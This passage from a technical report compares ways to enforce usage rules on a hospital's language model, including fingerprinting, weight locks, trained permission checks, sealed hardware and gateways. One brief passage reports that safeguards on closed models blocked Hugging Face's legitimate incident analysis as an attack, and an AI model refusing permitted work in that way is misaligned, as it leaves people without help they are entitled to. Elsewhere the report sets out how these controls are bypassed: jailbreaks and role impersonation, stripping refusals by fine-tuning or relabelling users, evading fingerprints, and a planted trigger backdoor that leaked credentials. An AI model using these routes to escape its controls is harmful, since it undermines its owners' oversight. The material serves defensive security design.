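| Obfuscation | Tangles the check with the model's code and structure | A skilled attacker can eventually remove it |
| Trusted execution environment | Runs the check and the model in isolated hardware | The owner must trust the hardware maker |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | Computes on encrypted numbers, and the owner decrypts only authorised answers | Often 1,000 to 100,000 times slower |
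| Mixture ("Melange") | Puts a small, essential part in hardware or encryption and obfuscates the rest | An attacker can buy answers and retrain the protected part |

The paper describes protected hardware as impractical for large models because suitable GPUs were not yet on general sale when it was written. The deployments in the previous section show that it is now practical. Encryption is still far too slow for use on a ward, and obfuscation gives no guarantee.

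### Why OML 1.0 punishes violations afterwards

OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, does not block anyone. The model answers with or without a token, and the owner relies on catching violations. They call this "next-day security". It works in four steps:

1. Before release, the owner trains the model to give secret responses to secret questions. These pairs are called fingerprints.
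2. The organisation running the model signs a licence, deposits money and agrees to request permission for every query.
3. Inspectors pose as ordinary users and ask some of the secret questions.
4. If a secret response comes back and no permission is on record, the organisation loses its deposit.

If the organisation skips permission for a share α of its queries, n secret questions detect this with probability 1 − (1 − α)^n. With 50 questions, an organisation that skips 10% is caught 99.5% of the time, but one that skips 1% only about 40% of the time. Deterring the second organisation would require a deposit of at least two and a half times what it gains by cheating.

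The method therefore needs many fingerprints. Cheng and colleagues put 1,024 into the language model Mistral-7B with little loss of quality, and roughly half or more survived ordinary fine-tuning. Fingerprints withstand deliberate evasion less well. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) found that a dishonest host could evade ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the model useful. The study shares several authors with OML.

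Inspectors also have to be able to ask the model questions. That is easy with a public chatbot, but a hospital's ward system is closed to outsiders, so the contract would have to give the company test accounts. A financial penalty is also a poor remedy for breaking R4, because by then a patient may have received help with self-harm.

### What a lock does for the five rules

An access key shows that someone possesses a secret, but not who they are, what job they have or why they are asking. None of the locks researchers have built can fully enforce any of the five rules by itself.

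| Rule | What happens with a lock alone |
|---|---|
| R1 | The ward application can hold the key, but any program that copies the key can load the model |
| R2 | The key works on any machine, unless special hardware holds it |
| R3 | The same key serves a pharmacist and a nurse |
| R4 | The key unlocks harmful answers along with useful ones |
| R5 | The company can withhold future keys but cannot recall an old one |

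Giving pharmacists a separate key for dose calculations would not solve R3, because they could share it. *Locket* (2025) rejects secret credentials for this reason. Its system looks up what each client may use and attaches adapters that make the model refuse everything else. This suits a service whose operator wants the restrictions, but an administrator who controls the software could run the model without the adapters.

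A lock stops an outsider who steals only the weight file from using it immediately. Ordinary encryption does this better, since nobody can fine-tune an encrypted file into a working model. A lock's possible advantage is that most of the weights can stay in ordinary memory while protected hardware holds only the key. Wang and colleagues put the secure memory available to programs on such hardware at around 10 megabytes, but for a model with 8 billion weights, a key containing 5% of them would take up about 800 megabytes at two bytes per weight, before counting their positions.

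## Models trained to check permissions themselves

A weight lock separates people who hold a secret from people who don't, but R3 requires the same model to treat a pharmacist and a nurse differently. One approach adds a permission label such as "pharmacist" to the input and trains the model to base its answer on that label. The model then serves as its own policy decision point. This training goes further than stating the rule in a prompt, which only guides the model. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) found that explicit lists of permitted tools reduced violations but never eliminated them.

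### SudoLM and early role labels

An early design, *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), trained Llama models to answer medical questions only when the system prompt contained a secret string of ten random tokens. Each training question came with a helpful answer and a refusal, and the model learned to prefer the answer when the string was present and the refusal when it was absent. Random guesses at the string never worked. The Llama 3 version answered or refused correctly in 99.8% of tests. GPT-4 scored its medical answers at 92.5 when the string was present, compared with 91.8 for a model with ordinary medical fine-tuning.

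SudoLM has only two access levels and one fixed string, so it cannot distinguish between pharmacists, nurses and visitors. Role labels allow more levels, but *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) reports that models generating answers under a role label were about 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate at access decisions than classifiers and refused more permitted requests.

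### Chain-of-Authorization

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, train a model to write out a permission check before it answers. The input consists of the user's labels in the system prompt, the question, and any retrieved documents and available tools with labels of their own. The model then generates four things in order:

1. The labels that the question, documents and tools require.
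2. The labels that the user has.
3. A decision on whether the user's labels cover all the required ones.
4. The answer, or a refusal that begins with "Sorry".

Nobody has labelled the model's own knowledge, so when a question concerns that knowledge, the model must recognise the subject in the first step. A policy engine could make the third step's comparison exactly.

In the training examples, the researchers gave the user matching labels, the wrong labels or only a "public" label. They kept the correct answer where the labels matched and replaced it with a refusal in the rest. They tested three models on hazardous science (WMDP), 57 academic and professional subjects (MMLU), questions about documents (SQuAD and CovidQA) and phone commands (Mobile-Actions). The table compares accuracy for authorised users after plain fine-tuning and after Chain-of-Authorization training.

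| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 61.8% → 59.6% | 68.2% → 67.8% | 67.5% → 69.0% |
| MMLU | 59.5% → 56.4% | 69.5% → 62.9% | 67.3% → 57.0% |
| SQuAD | 86.6% → 84.7% | 89.5% → 86.1% | 89.7% → 83.2% |
| CovidQA | 63.2% → 60.9% | 67.6% → 62.1% | 66.0% → 57.9% |
| Mobile-Actions | 95.2% → 94.5% | 95.3% → 95.0% | 95.8% → 96.1% |

The average loss is 3.3 percentage points, but Mistral lost more than ten points on MMLU. The paper's description of performance as nearly identical to plain fine-tuning is therefore accurate for phone commands but not for MMLU.

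The models refused nearly 100% of unauthorised requests, but the smallest did worst, failing to refuse 6.5% of WMDP questions from public users even without an attack. The researchers then tried known jailbreak phrasings, persuasive rewrites and an automated search for prompts that would get past the refusals. No method succeeded more than 0.27% of the time on the two larger models, while the most effective one succeeded 9.1% of the time on the smallest.

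In the same tests, SudoLM answered 79% to 100% of questions from users with the wrong label, without any attack. The comparison may be unfair to SudoLM, partly because it was built for two levels. In addition, Li and colleagues' own method had failed to learn at one learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), and they trained SudoLM at half that rate, though its different training procedure may need a lower rate.

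The researchers counted any reply containing "Sorry" as a refusal, so an apology followed by the forbidden answer would have counted as one. Accuracy for unauthorised users was close to zero in the ordinary tests, which suggests that such replies were rare there. The attack tests did not include this accuracy check.

The written check affects the answer. When the researchers inserted a false finding of "no permission" into it, refusals of lawful requests rose from 0% to 100%. Someone who controls the serving software could probably insert a false finding of permission instead.

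### Activation-Space Anchored Access Control

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It relies on the observation that the same question produces different activations under different permissions, and that these activations form clusters in the model's middle layers. The researchers first run a small labelled sample through the model, then average the activations for each permission to get that permission's "anchor".

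The input is a question and the user's permission. The system measures how far the current activations are from that permission's anchor. If the distance is small, the model answers normally, and if it is large, the system refuses. In between, it shifts the activations before the model continues:

h_new = h + α(c_user − h) − β Σ(c_other − h)

Here h is the current activation, c_user is the anchor for the user's permission, and the sum covers the anchors of permissions the user lacks. The researchers chose α = 0.6 and β = 0.02. As an invented example with one number instead of thousands, suppose the nurse's anchor is 2, the pharmacist's is 8 and the current activation is 6. The new value is 6 + 0.6 × (2 − 6) − 0.02 × (8 − 6) = 3.56, which is much closer to the nurse's anchor. The model can therefore give a restricted answer instead of refusing.

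They tested versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 11,000 synthetic company questions, with five departments as the permissions. They measured violations by counting restricted terms in the answers and did not count correct refusals. The trained models had a violation rate of 0.5% to 0.9%, compared with 1.8% to 3.3% when the system prompt stated the rules. But the rate was only 2.5% to 4.7% with no rules, so the questions seldom drew out restricted terms even then.

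The score for satisfying authorised requests was two points higher on Llama than with rules in the prompt, unchanged on Qwen and six points lower on Gemma. Attacks such as impersonating another role succeeded 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 28% to 31% when the rules were in the prompt. Response times rose by 10% to 25%.

The refusal threshold, rather than the steering, may account for most of the protection. When Zhang and colleagues turned off the pull towards the user's anchor, the violation rate was 1.3%, the same as at their chosen strength. Turning off the push away from other anchors also made no difference. Steering did make answers more useful to authorised users. The lower threshold interferes with some authorised requests, since the researchers set it so that about 5% of those in their calibration sample would be steered or refused.

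### Permit

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, also adjust activations but learn a separate adjustment for each permission. The input is a question, a document and the user's permission. At one layer of the model, Permit does the following:

1. It reduces the thousands of activations h to 32 numbers, z = Rh.
2. It transforms them with values specific to the permission, z′ = Wz + b.
3. It converts the difference back to full size and adds half of it, h_new = h + 0.5 × Rᵀ(z′ − z).

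The model then generates its answer from the adjusted activations. Training adjusts R, which all permissions share, and a separate W and b for each permission. With four permissions, Llama-3.1-8B needs about 135,000 trained parameters, less than 0.002% of the model's size. This is enough because permissions affect activations in a small number of directions. In Llama, 17 of 4,096 dimensions captured 80% of the variation.

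The researchers used a hospital management dataset with four roles and added four permission levels to it for testing. In one example, a user asks for a patient's personal details. At level 1, the answer discloses only that the visit concerned health. Level 2 adds age, sex and symptoms, level 3 adds the name, and level 4 adds the address and telephone number. Even the level 4 answer omits the identity number that the user requested, and it reports a suspected growth as a diagnosis.

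| Control | Leaks, Llama-3.1-8B | Leaks, Qwen2.5-7B | F1, Llama | F1, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 97.0% | 85.3% | 77.3% |
| Rules in the system prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% | 83.2% | 53.8% |
| Permit, better version | 0.0% | 2.5% | 82.8% | 80.4% |

F1 here penalizes both missing and wrong words in the permitted fields. Permit lowered Llama's score by 2.5 points and raised Qwen's, perhaps because training also taught Qwen the expected answer format. The study gives no rate of correct refusals because most answers are partial. When users claimed administrator rights or told the model to ignore its rules, Llama leaked in 1.0% of cases with Permit and 14.0% with rules in the prompt. The zero leak rate in the table comes from about 300 test questions per level, so the true rate at each level is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

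### Leaks that a text filter misses

Sun and colleagues argue that outside rules act on whole documents or fields and can miss what a model infers or recombines. Suppose a filter removes every milligram amount from answers to nurses. The model might still write "double yesterday's dose", and the nurse who gave yesterday's dose would know the amount. An adjustment inside the model acts before the model chooses any words, so it could in principle suppress both the number and the indirect wording.

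Sun and colleagues did not test this advantage in their experiments. They counted a leak only when the answer contained text that matched a forbidden field, so "double yesterday's dose" would not have counted. A text search for the forbidden fields could have blocked every leak they recorded, and none of their comparisons included an outside filter. A guard model can also judge meaning, and the hospital can prevent many leaks by deleting forbidden fields before a record reaches the model. Sun and colleagues recommend using Permit alongside existing access controls.

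### Separate adapters for each role

A developer can also put restricted knowledge in an adapter and load it only for authorised users. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes such a system. It is also called LOCKET but is separate from the 2025 system of that name. It has one adapter trained on original documents and another trained on the same documents with personal details masked. A small router checks for a secret key at the start of the prompt and picks the first adapter if the key is correct, or the second if it is wrong or missing.

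Nothing later in the prompt can change that choice, because the model processes text from left to right and its activations at the first position cannot depend on later words. The router chose correctly for all 3,922 test prompts, including jailbreaks, and no other token in the vocabulary of about 128,000 opened the restricted adapter. Chain-of-Authorization lacks this protection because the model writes its check after reading the whole question. However, ordinary software could select the adapter just as reliably, and it could use the staff login instead of a secret that people might share.

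The masked adapter still leaked a little. On court cases, attackers who had to pick a person's name from 50 candidates were right 23% to 66% of the time with the key and 5% to 12% without it. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time, although clues in the surrounding text may explain some of the difference. A stolen key works until the owner replaces it and refits the router, which does not require retraining the adapters.

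Some users have several roles, so their adapters must work together. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of merging the adapters for each user's permitted subjects and found almost no difference. However, Llama answered only about 0.5% of the test questions correctly with either method, so the test was unlikely to reveal a difference. They also conclude that merged adapters do not provide strict isolation, because statistical tests could still partly detect which subjects a model had been trained on.

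### Withheld knowledge and missing knowledge

A model trained with SudoLM or Chain-of-Authorization still has the restricted knowledge in its weights when it refuses a request. A different label may release that knowledge, and fine-tuning may remove the refusal. A model that never learned the knowledge cannot release it, although someone can still train the model on it later.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) measured this difference. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject before the model's original training. Virology texts, for example, always update the virology module but update the shared weights only about half the time. Removing the module removes most of what the model learned from those texts.

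The researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on four restricted subjects, then tried to restore a removed subject by fine-tuning on about 500,000 tokens. The fine-tuning mostly reversed unlearning, which is further training meant to erase knowledge. GRAM resisted it about as well as models that had never seen the subject, and so did adapters trained on top of a model without the subject. With much more data, an attacker could partly restore the subject in any of these models.

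GRAM covered five combinations of subjects in one training run, while training a separate model for each combination took five. Its modules also worked together without loss of performance, whereas adapters generally performed worse when several were combined. The results held in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out tasks. They also warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a restricted subject from a permitted one when the two overlap.

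### R3 with labels and with adapters

Suppose Amina and a nurse each ask for a patient's morphine dose. With Chain-of-Authorization, the gateway checks each login and adds the user's role to the system prompt. For Amina, the model writes that the question requires the pharmacist label, finds that she has it and calculates the dose. For the nurse, it finds that the role doesn't match the required label and refuses. If the model misclassifies the nurse's question as a general one about morphine, it answers. With Permit, the nurse might receive general information about the drug without the dose.

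If the company used adapters, it would train one on the hospital's dosing protocols, and the gateway would load it only for pharmacists. The nurse's question would go to the base model, which cannot reveal protocols it never learned. But ordinary morphine doses are in public textbooks, so the base model probably knows them. It could give the nurse an answer that is wrong for this ward, which is more dangerous than a refusal. Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested separate sub-models for each permission. The sub-models restricted some information, but they did not refuse unauthorised questions and often answered them correctly.

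R3 would therefore still need a check that refuses requests. Adapters are better suited to private knowledge, such as the protocol of an unpublished drug trial. Keeping all dosing knowledge out of the base model would be more thorough, but would probably make the model worse at explaining overdoses and drug interactions to doctors.

### Labels, new roles and control of the weights

All three labelling methods need a trusted component outside the model to supply the label. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume secure authentication, with no stolen logins or tampering. A gateway that has verified the user's role can already enforce R3 on the dose form without error, so the model's own check is useful mainly for free text.

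A model trained to check permissions itself is likely to refuse a restricted request, but its refusal is not guaranteed. In the attack tests on the larger Chain-of-Authorization models, at most two of 732 restricted questions got through under any one method, whereas a policy engine would have denied every request from a user with the wrong role.

Adding a role also takes work. Chain-of-Authorization adds each new label to the model's vocabulary and trains the model on examples that use it. Permit needs a new W and b, about 1,000 numbers, and the anchor method needs labelled examples and probably new thresholds. The hospital can avoid some retraining by using labels for permissions, such as "may calculate doses", instead of jobs. The policy engine can then change who receives a label without changing the model.

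None of these methods protects the company from the hospital. A hospital administrator who controls the serving software can label every user a pharmacist, remove Permit's adjustment or turn off the steering. If the weights are readable, the administrator can also fine-tune the model to remove the refusals that Chain-of-Authorization taught it. All three studies tested only attacks made through prompts, so the low success rates they report do not apply to someone who holds the weights.

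## Choosing between external guards and embedded modules

A control does not bind the hospital if the hospital can switch it off or remove it by further training. The company's choice therefore depends mostly on whether it must restrain the hospital itself or only help the hospital restrain staff and outsiders.

In the table below, the gateway runs on the company's servers in front of the only copy of the model. The other three designs go to the hospital along with a copy of the model.

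| Property | Company's gateway | Sealed copy | Weight lock | Trained permission check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is every use checked? | Yes, if the server accepts only the gateway | Every load, but queries only if the sealed software checks them | No, only whether the key is present | Every prompt, by the model itself |
| Who can tamper? | The company's staff, or someone who breaks into the gateway | Someone who defeats the hardware or finds an export flaw | Anyone with the key, or with data for retraining | Anyone who controls the weights or the role labels |
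| How fast can a rule change? | Within minutes | At the next renewal, or with a new image | Only in later versions | After retraining, unless only the labels change |
| Does it work offline? | No | Until the authorisation expires | Yes | Yes |
| How fine can the rules be? | Each user, request and answer | Program, machine and licence, or finer with a gateway inside | Possession of a key | Role and subject of the question |
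| What happens on failure? | It refuses requests, if configured to | The model stops | Answers may be wrong without warning | It answers a forbidden question or refuses a permitted one |

If the company trusts the hospital and only wants pharmacists and nurses treated differently, a gateway that the hospital runs is the simplest choice. Patient data stays in the building, and the gateway can apply R3 to each request. If the company doesn't trust the hospital, only the options in the first two columns offer much protection.

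Designs that resist tampering are often slow to change. *PDRIMA* (2025), a system that checks the integrity of protected software on Arm chips, compiles its policy into the software image. Neither an attacker nor the owner can edit the policy without rebuilding and re-signing the image. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* instead keeps rules out of the guardian so that owners can update them separately.

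Suppose a clinician finds that the model answers a question R4 forbids. On a hosted service, the company can add a rule within minutes. If the rules are part of a sealed image, the company has to build, test and sign a new image and approve its measurement, and then the ward has to restart the model.

### Revocation exposure

Revocation exposure is the number of answers the hospital can still get after the company revokes its licence. If the ward sends q requests an hour and can keep using the model for t hours, then:

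exposure = q × t

The earlier figure of 10,000 requests a day is about 417 an hour. The hosted gateway reuses a decision for up to 5 minutes. The sealed copy has a 24-hour authorisation and tries to renew it every hour.

| Deployment | Longest use after revocation | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with a fresh check for every request | None | 0 |
| Hosted, with a 5-minute cache | 5 minutes | About 35 |
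| Sealed, and the hospital lets the refusal through | 1 hour | About 417 |
| Sealed, and the hospital blocks renewal messages | 24 hours | 10,000 |
| Readable weights | No limit | 3.65 million in the first year |

The hosted figures apply only if the company runs the gateway and updates its licence record immediately. If the hospital ran the gateway, the exposure would be the same as in the last row.

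These figures also assume that the ward keeps sending questions at its usual rate. A hospital that expects to lose access could run the server at full speed. If the server can handle ten times the normal load, the hospital could get 100,000 answers in the 24-hour window. The company can prevent this with a rate limit in the gateway or in the measured software.

The fixed number of answers per renewal suggested earlier would also cap the total. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026), an individual proposal submitted to the internet standards body IETF and still a work in progress, identifies rollback as the main concern with such counters. An administrator could restore an older snapshot of the virtual machine, which would return the counter to its earlier value. The proposal would keep the count in protected state that a restored snapshot cannot reset. The software would not have to make a permanent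 write for every token. It could, for example, reserve 500 answers at a time and lose the unused ones if it crashed.

### The five rules in three deployments

| Rule | Hosted service | Sealed copy at the hospital | Openly published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: ward application only | Survives as a rule about which program may send requests | Survives if the measured software verifies the application | Fails |
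| R2: approved machines | Survives, because the company chooses the machines | Survives unless someone defeats the hardware | Fails |
| R3: pharmacists only | Depends on honest role records, with errors on free text | The same, if the sealed software checks requests | Only where the operator chooses to enforce it |
| R4: no help with self-harm | Survives with the guard's errors | The same, if the guard is inside the sealed software | Only where the operator chooses to enforce it |
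| R5: ends on revocation | Survives, with a delay of minutes at most | Survives, with a delay of up to one authorisation period | Fails |

In the hosted service, the hospital never loads the model, so R1 must be rewritten as a rule about who may call it. The gateway identifies the ward application by a credential, which a hospital programmer might copy into another program. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends keeping weights on secure servers instead of local devices, and hosting is the most direct way to do this.

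Hosting also lets the company notice misuse that no single check would catch. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic discovered uses of Claude that could support biological weapons development partly because it oversees the system the model runs on. Anthropic banned the accounts involved in misuse. However, customers have to send patient data outside their organization and cannot correct the provider's false denials. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI agents, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its analysis as an attack and blocked it, so its staff turned to open-weight models.

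Whether the sealed copy enforces R3 and R4 depends on what the company puts into the image. A sealed inference server without a gateway enforces R2 and R5 but answers any question it receives.

With openly published weights, anyone can download the model and run it without the ward application, an approved machine or a licence check. The hospital can still put its own gateway and guard model in front of its copy, which would protect its patients and restrain its staff, but other people who download the weights don't have to. Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, points out that permanent release also benefits users, who can keep running the model if the developer withdraws it or changes its terms. That continuity is valuable to a ward that relies on dose calculations, but R5 is meant to let the company end it.

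### What is available and whom it stops

Ansari's September 2026 feasibility taxonomy separates whether a control exists from whom it can stop, two questions that product descriptions tend to mix. Fifteen of its twenty mechanisms already have a commercial basis in production, including customer licensing, output filters, rate limits and procedures for suspending access. The company could therefore assemble most of a hosted deployment from existing products.

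Of the twenty mechanisms, nine are rated adequate against a deployer of low capability. Seven of those nine are enforcement mechanisms, such as filters and permission checks, and none of the seven is still adequate at medium capability. Against a state running its own servers, seventeen of the twenty are inadequate, and the other three (hardware attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits) are only partly effective. The rating for rate limits assumes that even a state must go through a commercial platform to reach large scale, but a hospital running a readable copy on its own server does not use one.

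Fine-tuning a model does not affect a separate classifier or an account suspension unless whoever fine-tunes the model also controls the platform. Ansari's ratings assume every enforcement mechanism can be bypassed through the model, so they understate how well a hosted guard withstands fine-tuning.

Ansari gives attestation of inference a lower readiness rating, "near-term", because none of the providers studied offered it through its model interface. The study left out Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, treating it as largely a repackaging of OpenAI's. But *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes an Azure service that runs a language model inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. Its public attestation policy lists the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. The rating therefore seems to understate availability,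 though this doesn't affect the separate ratings of how well attestation resists an attacker.

### The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published guidance for organisations that run open-weight models. The guidance warns that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Someone may also have removed the model's safety behaviour before the organisation received the file.

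The two companies recommend layered controls that an operator can update quickly: filters on inputs and outputs, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight. They argue that retraining a model and redistributing its weights may take too long when a new threat appears. This is a good argument for external guards, but the operator has to run them, so the advice doesn't help the company enforce its policy on an unwilling hospital.

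Under the guidance, organisations should also establish where a model came from before they test its behaviour. Behavioural tests can miss a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a particular trigger. The security company ProjectDiscovery planted one in an open Qwen model using a public dataset and a rented GPU. When the model ran in a coding tool and the trigger appeared, it leaked the project's credentials. A medical model with such a flaw could pass every test of R4 that didn't contain the trigger. A signature would reveal later tampering, but not a backdoor already present at signing. Under the guidance, the organisation should record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

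NVIDIA followed this on 1 December with Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for finding and reducing such risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that a public safety index now uses the two companies' list of risks and tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests. Without the legitimate requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A general index still cannot test whether a hospital's gateway can distinguish pharmacists from nurses.

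### A gateway inside the sealed software

The company can combine the two designs by putting the gateway and the content guard inside the sealed image and withholding the model's key from any other configuration. One request would then go through these steps:

1. The company builds an image with a gateway, a policy engine, a guard model and an inference server. Only the gateway accepts outside connections.
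2. The hospital starts the image, and the company's key broker releases the key after the attestation and licence checks described earlier.
3. Amina's dose request reaches the gateway over an encrypted connection, with a role statement signed by the hospital.
4. The policy engine applies R1, R3 and R5, and the inference server produces an answer.
5. The guard model checks the answer against R4, and the gateway releases or blocks it.

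As with the measured content filter described earlier, an administrator who removes any of these parts gets no key.

Researchers have built several parts of this design. *EnclaveX* (2026) supplies decryption keys only after the virtual machine, the GPU and the running application have all passed its checks. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), only the model's owner can supply the key, only the client can ask questions, and the owner's connection receives none of the answers. Once the model is ready, the software also rejects a second key that would overwrite it. The hospital would want this separation to keep patients' answers from the company.

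Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, measured a system that puts the checks themselves inside protected hardware. They designed it for regulators who want to inspect AI agents without seeing the weights. For each user request, a planning model writes the expected sequence of tool calls. The system builds a manifest from this sequence, the permitted operating system calls, the applicable privacy law and conditions for stopping. A reference monitor checks every action against the manifest before the agent can carry it out.

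Most of these comparisons are exact, but a language model judges compliance with privacy law. In one example, a hospital's scheduling agent sends a patient's laboratory results to an insurer for payment. If the agent sends the same results to a marketing company, a different legal provision applies and the outcome changes.

The exact checks made no errors in the tests. The judge's results varied with the model that acted as the agent.

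| Agent model | Privacy violations blocked | Permitted disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

These percentages come from a pool of 75 forbidden and 75 permitted disclosures, of which Duddu and colleagues scored only those the agent attempted. The tools were simulated and returned placeholder responses.

The monitor, one of the exact checks, observes each tool call but not the operating system calls that a compromised tool can make while it runs. On 100 test cases, the monitor alone prevented 74% of the forbidden system calls, and adding restrictions in the operating system raised this to 100%. The company's image would need similar restrictions to prevent a flaw in the inference server from letting weights or unchecked answers bypass the gateway. However, KNOX's hardware evidence covers the state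 of the system at launch and does not directly prove that the restrictions for a particular request were installed.

### Cost, updates and shared failures

Sealing the gateway reduces speed only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that confidential GPUs slow a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7% and one with 70 billion by almost nothing, though badly configured software can cause a much larger slowdown. KNOX's records and signatures added less than 1% overhead, not counting the time the judge takes to reach a verdict.

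Suppose an answer normally takes 10 seconds. Confidential mode adds up to 0.7 seconds and the records up to 0.1. A guard model that writes 823 tokens, the typical length measured earlier for gpt-oss-safeguard, adds about 8.2 seconds at 100 tokens a second. Almost all the extra delay comes from the guard, which would take about as long outside the sealed software. The guard also needs GPU memory on the hospital's machine.

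Updates can be faster than in the Friday evening example if the company measures the policy separately from the program. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes attesting the hash of the active filtering policy alongside the hashes of the model and the serving code, and recording every policy change in a signed log. The company could then approve a new version of R4 without rebuilding the image. At the next renewal, the broker would accept the new hash and reject the old one, which would also keep the hospital from returning to a weaker policy.

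The main disadvantage is that all the protections can fail together. An attacker who extracts the weights from the protected memory can run them without the gateway, the guard or the renewal check, so a better guard would not limit the damage. KNOX excludes physical attacks and does not eliminate side channels. *KingsGuard* (2026) criticises protected hardware designs for assuming that the chip and the software inside it are flawless. Its own processor tracks sensitive data and lets it leave only through authorised paths, even if the protected software has a flaw. This made the hardware 10.8% larger and programs 5.69% slower. However, the prototype is a RISC-V processor, and the company's large model needs GPUs.

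Failures unrelated to attacks also spread. If the guard model crashes, a gateway that blocks unchecked answers stops the whole ward from using the model. The hospital should keep its own separate gateway in front of the sealed image. Then an error in the company's copy of R3 would not automatically give nurses access to dose calculations, and the hospital could change its staff rules without waiting for the company.

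### Copying through permitted answers

External guards and embedded modules control whether an answer reaches the user, but not what happens to it afterwards. The hospital can save each question with its permitted answer and train another model to give the same answers. The new model has its own weights, so the company's encryption, gateway and licence check don't apply to it. Das accepts this limit and does not try to stop anyone from training on ordinary answers they are allowed to collect.

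At 10,000 requests a day, normal ward use produces 3.65 million question-and-answer pairs a year. A rate limit strict enough to prevent copying would probably also prevent the ward from working. The hospital might need far fewer pairs if it only wanted to copy the dose calculations, as explained earlier in the discussion of OML. The copy would probably be weaker on subjects the ward seldom asks about.

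The company can make copying less efficient by withholding information that the ward doesn't need. Some systems return the probability of every possible next token, or numbers from inside the network, and a copy can learn much more from these than from the final text. Das proposes that protected software withhold this information until it has checked the recipient, the type and amount of data, the total already released and the current policy. The check must also cover debugging tools, shared memory and the links between GPUs, because the same data could leak through any of them. A software gateway can apply these rules, but it cannot by itself show that the other routes are closed. Hardware-backed enforcement gives stronger assurance for this internal data, but none for ordinary answers.

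Detection is easier on a hosted service, where the company might notice an account that asks about every drug in alphabetical order. With a sealed copy that hides questions from the company, only the measured software could look for such patterns. Neither the company nor the software would detect a hospital that trained a model on its archive of genuine ward questions and answers. The licence can forbid that training, but the company can hardly require the hospital to delete the answers, since many will be part of patients' medical records.
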